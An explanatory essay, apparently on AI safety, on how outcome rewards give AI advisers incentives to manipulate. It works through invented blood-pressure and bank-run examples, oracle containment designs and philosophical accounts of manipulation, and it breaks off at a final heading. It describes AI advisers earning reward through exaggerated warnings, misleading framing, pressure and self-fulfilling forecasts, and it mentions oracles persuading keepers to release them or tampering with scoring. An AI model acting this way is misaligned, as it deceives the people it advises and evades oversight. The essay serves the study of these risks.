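# Legitimate and manipulative influence when an AI's advice is meant to change outcomes

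## How advice earns a reward by changing what people do

An AI adviser is a system whose only act is to send messages that someone else may act on. Examples include a chatbot that answers medical questions and a phone app that sends a daily prompt to walk more. Useful advice influences people, meaning it changes what they believe, want or do. This influence may be legitimate, as when a patient learns what a drug does and decides to take it. It may also be manipulation, which is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works, although philosophers dispute the exact definition. Anyone who trains an adviser to get good results has to distinguish legitimate influence from manipulation, and the simplest way of training for results does not do this.

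### Training without an answer key

Developers improve many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes two common sources of the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model on them, and use that model's scores as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the response with a known right answer and gives, for instance, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

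Checking against a right answer works well for mathematics and code. Elsewhere, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out, an exact reference answer may be unavailable or insufficient. For example, there is no answer key for whether a particular person, given their blood pressure and worries about side effects, should start taking a drug. But we can check how they are doing six months later. An outcome reward is a delayed training signal computed from what happened after the adviser gave its advice.

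The reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known case for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object that human experts rate advice before anyone has followed it, so the system can never learn a strategy that the experts underrate. They would rather let a health assistant learn from the user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels, or from the user's report of pain after trying a remedy. The argument is strong for advice, because a doctor who reads a draft message can check its facts but can only guess whether the patient will still be taking the pills months later.

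Delayed outcomes already work as a training signal for forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about past news events. They hid everything published after a cutoff date from the model and rewarded it for the accuracy of its probabilities. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the average squared error of those probabilities fell from 0.247 to 0.179, which was also lower than the error of a model from the same family about seven times its size. The model could earn more only by predicting better, because its forecasts could not change events that had already happened. An adviser's message, by contrast, is one of the causes of the outcome that determines its reward.

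Researchers have built advisers that learn in this way, on a small scale. In a Google trial, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, let an algorithm choose the theme and the hour of a daily message to users of the Fitbit activity tracker. The reward was the relative change in steps,

(*y* − *y*₀) / *y*₀,

where *y* is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and *y*₀ is the same user's average on comparable days in the month before the study. After one month this group walked 296 more steps a day than people who received no messages. After two months the gain was 210 steps, and the algorithm's lead over randomly chosen messages was no longer statistically significant. The effect is modest, but it came from nothing except messages.

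### A thousand people and one drug

In an invented example, an AI adviser writes to 1,000 people with high blood pressure who are each deciding whether to take a drug that has side effects. After six months, a nurse measures everyone's blood pressure, and the adviser earns a reward of 1 for each person at the target and 0 for everyone else. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that everyone who takes the drug reaches the target and no one else does.

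| What the adviser sends | People at the target (the reward) | Gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 0 |
| A plain explanation of benefits and side effects | 420 | 120 |
| A warning that exaggerates the danger of refusing | 500 | 200 |

The baseline is what people would have believed, wanted or done without the advice. In the table, this is 300 people taking the drug. Uptake is whether a user acts on the advice, which here means taking the drug.

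An adviser whose messages change nothing gets a reward of 300, the same as if it had stayed silent. Every message then scores the same, so training can't favor one over another. Any reward above 300 comes from changing what people do. A rule against influence would therefore forbid both the plain explanation, which adds 120 people, and the warning, which adds 200. With no rule at all, the warning scores 80 higher, because the reward counts the people at the target regardless of how each of them came to take the drug.

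Subtracting the baseline does not help with this, because it turns 420 and 500 into 120 and 200, and the warning is still 80 ahead. The baseline does show how much difference the advice made, but that difference is harder to establish than the table suggests, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without a message. Comparing people with how they were beforehand does not solve this, because people change without any manipulation, and many of the changes are good, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. The Fitbit study enrolled people between February and June, so a user who walked more because the weather had improved would have raised the reward of whichever message arrived that morning. Lee and colleagues could separate the effect of the advice from that of the season because one group received no messages.

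The table also shows only which message scores best. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may have an incentive to influence people but never act on it, because it lacks the data, training or capacity. An adviser that never tries an exaggerated warning during training will not discover that the warning scores 500. The concern is greater for advisers that are more capable or try a wider range of messages.

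Similar payment rules exist for human organisations, some of which use AI in their care. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, began a ten-year test of such rules in July 2026. The *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency in charge of Medicare, says the approach "rewards results, not activities". Under CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, organisations that manage chronic illness through apps and remote monitoring receive up to half of their yearly fee as they go, and the rest depends largely on results. For high blood pressure, success could mean a fall of 10 mmHg in systolic pressure, the upper number in a reading, or a final reading below 130/80. In the first year, half of an organisation's patients must meet all their targets for it to avoid a cut for poor results.

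### Refusals that count as failures

The totals in the table don't show who changed their minds. A plain explanation might lead 160 new people to take the drug, while 40 of the original 300 decide against it after reading about the side effects. The total would still be 420. The reward counts those 40 people as losses, even though they received what advice is supposed to provide.

In some groups the losses can outnumber the gains. For *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions*, Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2010) recruited 1,528 volunteers through a Norwegian television programme and asked them to imagine being a 40-year-old man with newly discovered high blood pressure and no other risk factors. Of those who decided without any information about the drug's effects, 80.3% said they would take it. Among people who first read one of three descriptions of the benefits, along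 with the drawbacks, between 55.9% and 66.4% said they would. Everyone then saw all three descriptions and fuller information about the condition, and decided again, and 46.9% said yes. An adviser rewarded for uptake among these volunteers would have done best by telling them nothing about the drug's effects.

A well-informed person at low risk can reasonably refuse the drug, so the refusals should not be read as errors. On the trial's figures, 70 in 1,000 men like the imagined patient would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years without the drug, and 56 in 1,000 with it. So 14 men in 1,000 avoid disease because of the drug, while all 1,000 take pills every day and risk the side effects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on a person's values, and volunteers who gave more weight to avoiding disease, relative to side effects and inconvenience, were more likely to accept. The choice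 was hypothetical, and refusal is harder to defend for someone at high risk, who stands to benefit more.

In the invented example, at least 80 of the 500 people would have turned the drug down after a plain explanation. Some of the 80 may be healthier for having taken it, and a public health official might think the exaggeration worthwhile. All 80 count as successes under the reward, even though none of them made the choice they would have made if they had been told the facts accurately.

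### Four routes from message to reward

A message can raise an outcome reward by informing a person's choice, swaying that choice through faulty means, changing what the person wants or counts as success, or changing later events or how someone measures them. One message may do several of these at once.

Ideally, the adviser earns the reward by informing people. One of the thousand feels well and assumes that his blood pressure can't be harming him. The adviser explains that high blood pressure often has no symptoms, tells him how much the drug would lower his risk, and lists the side effects. He decides to take the drug, and the reward rises by 1.

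The exaggerated warning influences the same man by faulty means. He hears that without the drug he will probably have a stroke within the year, he is frightened, and the reward again rises by 1. An adviser can also mislead without saying anything false. In the Norwegian figures, the fall from 70 in 1,000 to 56 in 1,000 can accurately be described as a cut of one fifth in relative terms or of 1.4 percentage points in absolute terms. Systematic reviews cited in Carling and colleagues' *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (2009) found that people who read the relative figure think the benefit is larger and are more inclined to choose treatment. An adviser rewarded for uptake would come to favour "one fifth" even if it did not represent the fact that this figure misleads.

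*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 60 patients with diabetes were given electronic pill bottles and 29 of them were also sent daily texts. An algorithm decided, among other things, whether a text should focus on the good results of taking the medicine, the bad results of skipping it, or the patient's loved ones. Its reward was the share of the day's doses that the patient took. It favoured texts about bad results at first and later moved towards neutral and positive ones. After adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher than in the group without messages, though with so few patients the plausible range ran from about 2 to 27. The researchers had written all the texts, and there is no sign that any text deceived anyone. The researchers kept the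 messages decent, since the reward only ranked the options they had written.

An adviser can also earn its reward by changing what a person wants, though this takes longer. One of the thousand patients might refuse the drug because it makes her drowsy and she cares most about feeling alert at work. Over months of friendly messages, the adviser could persuade her to care most about the reading on the cuff, so that she starts the pills. It could do this without telling her anything false. If patients may set their own targets, an easier method would be to persuade her that a laxer target is good enough. The same problem could arise in Silver and Sutton's design, in which users' feedback, such as how satisfied they are, continually adjusts the reward. They present the feedback as a way to find and correct mistakes in the reward. It can serve that purpose as long as users' satisfaction is independent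 evidence, which it no longer is once the adviser's messages shape what satisfies them.

The remaining way to earn the reward is to change what people do after the choice. The adviser might tell a man who has given up the drug to start again shortly before the six-month measurement. Or, where patients send in their own readings, it might suggest taking several and reporting the lowest. Even with no AI involved, recorded blood pressure can be far from the real value. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Pilot Study of Intelligent Office Blood Pressure Measurement Model in Shanghai, China*, compared routine records with automatic measurements of similar patients. Staff typed in the routine records by hand, and these included readings that patients reported by telephone. In the routine records, 90.2% of patients were below the threshold of 140/90, compared with 42.0% in the automatic measurements.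 Wu and colleagues suspect that doctors were trying to meet official targets, and that patients misremembered or understated their home readings.

The average systolic gap between the two methods was 12.3 mmHg, more than the 10 mmHg fall that Medicare's test could count as a success. *Association of an Automated Blood Pressure Measurement Quality Improvement Program* found that a systolic reading of 138 was suspiciously common at a group of US clinics even after they had switched to automatic devices, notably as the last reading of a visit. A nurse who repeats a high reading and stops at the first one under 140 would produce that pattern without falsifying anything.

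CMS has taken precautions against false reporting. It requires a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits its own readings, forbids manual entry, asks for the average of at least three readings, and may audit the values and take money back. These rules make it much harder to report a false count of 500. They don't address the exaggerated warning, because it really does bring 500 people to the target.

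## Why restricting an AI to advice leaves the incentive to steer

### An AI that only answers questions

An old proposal for making a very capable AI safe is to build an oracle AI, which does nothing except answer questions. It can't move money, run machinery or give orders, so it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and warned that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". Bostrom returned to the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, an oracle could be a mere tool or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Such an agent may have something to gain from what its readers do.

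Critics recognized early on that an AI restricted to advice could still affect the world through the people who act on it. *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers a programmer who forbids an AI to have any effect on the world except through its answers. The rule exempts the one channel that matters, since people can be persuaded, and a far more intelligent system might be very good at persuading them. One reader commented, "An Oracle has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice." (An actuator is the part of a machine that moves things.) The blood-pressure adviser is an oracle in this sense. It only gave advice, but its exaggerated warning put 200 more people on the drug.

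### Finding incentives in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a way to find such incentives from a drawing, before anyone trains the system. The drawing is a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. It contains the AI's decision, the reward, and the other variables that matter, and its arrows never form a loop. For an adviser that earns an outcome reward, the simplest version is a chain:

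message → belief → choice → outcome → reward

An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can gain reward by changing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over *X* exactly when its arrows lead from the decision to *X* and then from *X* to the reward.

The definition behind this rule is a thought experiment. Let the adviser send its best-scoring message, but give *X* the value *X*′ that it would have had under some different message. There is a control incentive over *X* if, for every best-scoring way of choosing messages, this swap changes the expected reward *U*:

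E[*U*(*X*′)] ≠ E[*U*].

In the blood-pressure example, the best-scoring message is the exaggerated warning, which brings 500 of 1,000 people to the target. If all 1,000 received it but their beliefs stayed as they would have been without any message, only 300 would reach the target. The warning gains the other 200 entirely by changing what people believe, so the adviser has a control incentive over belief.

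The adviser's message affects its reward through the patient's choice and her blood pressure, so control incentives are possible over both. A fuller diagram would add arrows for other routes to the reward, through what the patient wants and how she takes her readings. It could also include her reliance on the adviser as a variable between the message and the reward. By contrast, an adviser for walkers has no control incentive over the weather, because no message can change it, even though better weather would raise the adviser's reward.

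An adviser can cause harm without having an incentive to. For example, a frightening message may spoil a patient's holiday. If the holiday has no effect on the adviser's reward, the adviser gains nothing by spoiling it or by taking care not to. Everitt and colleagues' definition leaves out side effects of this kind.

The diagram shows why limiting an AI to advice achieves less than it seems to. The limit removes other decisions the AI might have made, such as ordering the drug itself, but leaves every arrow in the chain in place. Cutting the arrow from message to belief would mean nobody learns anything from the advice. Cutting the arrow from belief to choice would make the advice pointless, and cutting the arrow from outcome to reward would mean no longer rewarding the AI for outcomes. Path-specific objectives are a subtler option. They keep all the arrows but give the AI no credit for effects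 that pass along the ones its designers select.

The diagram also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The plain explanation and the exaggerated warning both follow the same path from message to belief to choice, so the criterion gives the same result for both.

The criterion shows that the arrows allow an incentive, but whether one exists depends on the numbers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives, and that someone has to know the causal relationships before drawing them. Carroll and colleagues stressed that a trained system may never act on an incentive it has, so the criterion doesn't predict behaviour. But in experiments, language models trained on users' feedback have learned to target the users most susceptible to manipulation.

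### A forecast that closes a bank

An AI rewarded only for accurate forecasts can still have an incentive to steer events. In an invented example, a newspaper asks an AI whether a bank will fail, and prints the answer. If the AI forecasts failure, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. If it forecasts survival, most depositors stay calm and the bank survives 95% of the time. The AI earns a point whenever its forecast comes true, so it scores higher on average by forecasting failure.

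| Forecast printed for each of 1,000 such banks | Banks that fail | Wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 990 | 10 |
| Survival | 50 | 50 |

The forecaster scores best by always predicting failure, which avoids 40 wrong forecasts but causes 940 more banks to fail. Its forecasts influence depositors, whose behaviour affects whether a bank fails and therefore the forecaster's score. This creates an incentive to predict failure even though the reward doesn't favour bank failures as such.

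Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Forecasters' usual safeguard is a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which honest probabilities earn the most on average, such as a penalty equal to the squared error. Suppose that announcing a 99% chance of a bank's failure causes it to fail 99% of the time, while announcing a 5% chance leads it to fail 5% of the time. Both forecasts are honest, but the expected penalty is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the 5% forecast. The forecast that makes the bank likely to fail therefore has an expected penalty about one-fifth as large.

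The mathematics of proper scoring rules is correct, but most work on them assumes that a forecast can't affect the event, which is false when advice is meant to change outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out this assumption, which McCarthy stated openly in 1956. Researchers call a forecast that changes the thing it forecasts a performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain, so a forecaster with influence gains by making events more predictable.

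The best-scoring forecast may not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe their own bank, where a published probability *p* of a run produces an actual probability of

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the probability of a run becomes exactly that number. These forecasts are called fixed points, and Oesterheld and colleagues use them as their standard of honesty. But under squared error the best forecast is 100%. A run then happens 94.6% of the time and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of either 10% or 90%. The forecaster gains by exaggerating because the exaggeration makes a run closer to certain.

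The same problem arises under other scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. If a question has two possible outcomes and there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, but they show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a class of rules that does deter it in a model with audits.

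However, honesty alone would not save the hypothetical bank. The 5% and 99% forecasts are both true, so somebody still has to choose which one to publish.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

If the problem is that a forecast influences the world through its readers, one remedy is to score it only when nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this design the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. As a worst case, they assume that the system is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would lead its keepers to release it, giving it the highest possible reward.

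The oracle writes an answer *o* to a question about some measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit. Usually the operators shut it down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the hidden answer against it. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

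where *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Because no one reads *o* when the reward counts, *o* can't affect *F* through readers. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody sees the forecast.

Suppose 6% of banks like the one in the example fail when the newspaper prints no forecast. A hidden forecast of 99% can't start a run, so its expected squared error is about 0.92, compared with about 0.06 for an honest forecast of 6%. The AI therefore no longer gains by frightening depositors. It may still have an incentive to tamper with the automatic scoring system, which Armstrong and O'Rourke assume is secure.

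If 1% of answers are withheld and the oracle is scored only on those, 100,000 questions give it only 1,000 scores to learn from, and the people who asked those 1,000 questions get no answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle either, because the first oracle might predict that they would, and its best forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

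The published forecasts can also be badly wrong, as Armstrong and O'Rourke show in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned its ordinary profit if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if people did. The network's error on hidden predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would ordinarily earn 6, it learned to predict 6, and publication then raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the counterfactual design gives no reward for finding it.

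This mismatch is sometimes an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about dangers want forecasts that help them prevent what is forecast. If an oracle forecasts 400 deaths in a flood and everyone leaves in time, the forecast was wrong but extremely useful. An oracle scored on the accuracy of its published answers would lose points for that forecast.

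In other cases the mismatch is a serious defect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone reading an answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false. If the reader's reaction affects the outcome, the answer "describes the wrong world". I think the objection is strong for a founder who asks about her start-up's chances, because her investors will read the answer too. It is much weaker for the flood, because people want to avoid what would happen if nobody read the answer.

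Advice is harder still, because it has to be judged by what happens when someone follows it. In an erasure, the 1,000 patients from the earlier example see no message, so 300 of them reach the target whether the hidden message was the plain explanation, the exaggerated warning or gibberish. Every message gets the same reward, so training can't favor one over another. The design therefore removes the incentive to inform people as well as the incentive to frighten them.

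Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise part of this problem. They write that the question of whether a medical treatment will work suits their oracle only if doctors test the treatment while the answer stays hidden. That is feasible for some questions. For example, doctors could give the drug to a group of patients, and the automatic system could score hidden forecasts of their blood pressure. Later patients could then read forecasts from an oracle with a good record, which would be valuable for advice. But the scores would not show whether an explanation helped anyone choose well or keep taking the pills, because no patient in the scored cases read one.

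### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can say. It chooses from a list of answers that its operators believe to be safe, in the simplest case "yes" and "no". A one-word answer leaves no room for an elaborate argument, a threat or a bribe. The oracle's reward must also depend only on the current question, since an oracle with a longer horizon could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. Two oracles could also split a dangerous message between them. If each can send five bits, which allows 32 answers, together they can send any of 1,024 combinations, and nobody has checked them all.

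Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't help in the bank example, because even if the only options are "failure" and "survival", an answer of "failure" is enough to start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that their design is unsuitable for questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely event likely. They recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle gives one.

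Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking an oracle which of several research projects to fund. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can learn from advice that people follow. The comparison gives some evidence of whether the advice helped, but the oracle could still earn more reward if its endorsement attracted better staff to the project.

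The blood-pressure adviser's list could include the plain explanation and leave out the exaggerated warning, which would lower the best available reward from 500 to 420. Using such a list is an improvement, and it resembles the trial of medication reminders in which the researchers wrote all the texts. But it depends on how well people check the list. A list that includes both "one fifth" and "1.4 percentage points" would still let the adviser favour the more persuasive figure. A short list also gives up much of what makes a conversational adviser useful, such as answering questions nobody foresaw.

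### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

Hiding answers and shortening them are ways to contain a system that might gain from influencing its readers. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) instead propose building a system that has no goals in the world, which they call "Scientist AI". It forms theories that explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It learns from a fixed dataset, and training changes only its internal settings, with no feedback from events that its answers cause.

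They acknowledge that this doesn't stop answers from having effects. Even a purely predictive system could be free to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. Their safeguards include asking about a world in which the answer has no influence, keeping no memory between questions, and having a second copy of the system assess whether showing the answer would do harm.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a follow-up by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), states the training condition more exactly. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a predictor for what its answers bring about after release. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of a model by checking which version's published forecasts came true. In the diagram, the arrows from message to outcome remain, but no arrow leads from that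 outcome to the training signal. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models.

The 2026 design also treats self-fulfilling forecasts differently. The predictor estimates what would happen if the newspaper printed each possible answer, and a separate program, the scaffold, selects which answer to release. If several answers would come true, the scaffold picks one using written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. For the invented bank, that rule would select the 5% forecast over the 99% one. People are still choosing between two outcomes for the bank, but they are doing it openly.

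Heitzig would remove even this choice by having the system report a range under a fixed mathematical rule. In the start-up example, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the system gave it. Under one version of the rule, the system reports the whole span from 10% to 90%. A narrower version is based on the founder's 40% chance of success without an answer, and gives a set of values between 10% and 40%, which leaves out both optimistic forecasts. The founder may not find either answer very useful. Either answer would also still affect her, which Heitzig regards as the purpose of asking.

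Training a forecaster only on events it cannot affect may not be enough to prevent steering. Turtel and colleagues trained their news forecaster on past events, but a model trained this way may behave differently once its forecasts can change what happens. Hudson lists this among the ways the problem could arise without anyone training for it. Another is that a model may learn to search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Economic competition could also favor forecasters that steer, if customers keep those whose predictions come true and drop the rest.

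Bengio and colleagues answer the doubt about training with a bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards the harm. Both arguments are plausible, but the bound depends on the values of *C* and *R*, which nobody has measured for a working system. The bound also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate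 misuse.

For advice, the larger difficulty comes after training. A predictor doesn't choose what to say to a patient, so someone has to add a program that does. *AI Safety* describes a similar setup for software, in which one program proposes a patch and another compares its predicted consequences with safety limits. An advice program could use the predictor to estimate how likely a patient is to reach the blood-pressure target after each possible message. Accurate estimates would be 30% after silence, 42% after the plain explanation and 50% after the exaggerated warning. A program that sends the message with the highest estimate would send the warning, even though the predictor was accurate and had no incentive to steer the patient.

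Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover agents built on top of the predictor. Their design includes a guardrail that withholds an output if the predicted risk of a specified harm is too high. The guardrail could block the exaggerated warning, but only if someone had specified manipulation as a harm and explained why the warning counts as manipulation when the plain explanation does not.

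## What philosophers count as manipulation

A guardrail that blocks manipulative messages needs a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have proposed many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in 2026, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. People often confuse the two.

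How we define manipulation limits what we can say about whether it is always wrong, and vice versa. If manipulation is every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and it is always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview is wrong, because one smart outfit gives an employer almost no evidence of how the candidate looks on other days. Few people would accept that conclusion. Defining manipulation as "wrongful influence" avoids the problem, but it doesn't help someone designing a guardrail, who would already have to know which influences are wrong.

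### Hidden influence

Almost all everyday manipulation involves the person's reasoning, although people often say that manipulation bypasses it. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case of bypassing reason if it worked as films portray it, because a flashed message would change what viewers buy without their thinking about it. In the blood-pressure example, the man who reads that he will probably have a stroke within the year weighs the drug against a stroke and draws a sensible conclusion from a false premise. If manipulation had to bypass his reasoning completely, the exaggerated warning would not count as manipulation.

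A more promising idea is that manipulation is hidden from the person it influences. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This definition fits a true but selectively framed message well. A patient who reads that the drug cuts his risk "by one fifth" sees an accurate number, but he probably doesn't notice that "1.4 percentage points" would have impressed him less.

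Nagging is the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and neither does an adviser that texts a patient every hour until he takes his pill. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds the case of a worker who wants a rival to lose a promotion. The rival is a recovering alcoholic, so the worker drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without trying to hide why.

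Klenk also objects that if manipulation must stay hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would be manipulating her only if she failed to notice, although he does the same thing either way. Regulators who accepted this definition might also find it easier to train the public to be alert than to restrain the manipulators. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would answer this objection. But according to Klenk, Susser and colleagues reject that change, and it would still not count nagging as manipulation.

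### Tricks and pressure

Noggle offered a different account in 1996, defining manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if it focuses too much on something less important. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the model case because he gives Othello a false belief about his wife and makes him jealous without cause.

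The exaggerated warning fits this account closely because it gives the patient a false belief about his risk and more fear than the risk warrants. The true figure "one fifth" can also count as a trick if it draws attention away from the more useful fact that the drug spares 14 men in 1,000.

It is less clear whose ideals matter. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own, so Iago counts as a manipulator because he knows that Othello's wife is faithful. It is unclear how the account applies to an AI adviser that has no view about how frightened a patient should be. The philosopher Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which a fear out of proportion to the risk falls short of the ideal whatever the adviser's view.

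Anne Barnhill's definition adds that the person must fall short in a way that is typically against their own interests, or probably is in the particular case. A frightening message to a high-risk patient might then not count as manipulation, because the patient is probably better off taking the drug. But exaggerated fears about one's health are typically bad for people, so the message might still be manipulative under Barnhill's definition.

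Peer pressure is a problem for all these versions. Students who mock a friend for staying sober lead him to believe, accurately, that they will keep mocking him until he drinks.

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation as a kind of pressure. Their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it and could still refuse, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. A chatbot could apply the same pressure by telling a patient how disappointed it will be if she skips today's dose.

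Pressure alone can't define manipulation either, because "one fifth" puts no pressure on anyone. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation. Several have therefore defined manipulation as trickery *or* pressure. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why we use a single word for two such different things.

### Reasons and mistakes

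Some philosophers try to explain what trickery and pressure have in common by how they affect a person's response to reasons. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons and that, as a result, she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. For example, a patient at high risk of stroke has good reason to take the drug. But if she takes it because a message convinced her that she will have a stroke this year, then on Renzo's account, she has still been manipulated.

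In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a doctor who uses a true statement to steer a patient. She is ninety and wants every treatment that might extend her life, but he has already decided not to give her an expensive one. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she "refuses" it. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her by using a weakness in her reasoning, which he had not created, to lead her away from what she wanted.

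An adviser that reports "one fifth" and leaves out "1.4 percentage points" exploits a similar weakness. Whether this omission leads a patient away from her reasons depends on which reasons count, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an unsettled question for all such accounts. For example, a man who hates taking pills has, in his own view, a reason to refuse them. A public health official might say that his health gives him a stronger reason to take them, and that "one fifth" helped him act on it.

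Noggle (2025) argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives a person a faulty belief or emotion. Pressure makes her act against her better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. A patient who still thinks he should refuse the drug, but takes it because he can't bear any more texts, makes this second kind of mistake.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that pressure always works through akrasia, and the example of the upset doctor supports his doubt. A patient who depends on her doctor may sensibly decide that keeping his goodwill is worth taking one pill a day. She makes no obvious mistake, yet he has pressured her. People may also call a choice a mistake merely because they disagree with it. An official who regards every refusal of the drug as an error will see manipulation wherever patients refuse.

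In a 2025 book, Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition. He thinks we call an influence manipulation when it makes sense to describe it as operating a person like a machine. Features that make this description more fitting include exploiting a psychological weakness, lacking transparency and having effects the person doesn't want. None of these is required, and the boundary is not sharp, which matches how people use the word. Anyone who builds a guardrail against manipulation therefore has to choose a threshold.

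The table applies these accounts to three messages. It supposes that whoever sends them means them to have their effect.

| Account | Exaggerated warning | "One fifth", with no other figure | Open nagging every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the exaggeration is hard to detect | Yes, if the framing is hard to notice | No |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes | Yes, if it inflates the apparent benefit | No |
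| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Renzo) | Yes | Yes, if it leads her away from her reasons | Yes, if she takes the pill only to stop the texts |
| Induced mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes | Yes, if she overestimates the benefit | Yes, if she gives in against her own judgment |
| No strict definition (Cohen) | To a high degree | To some degree | To some degree |

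None of these accounts would normally count the plain explanation as manipulation.

### An adviser indifferent to reasons

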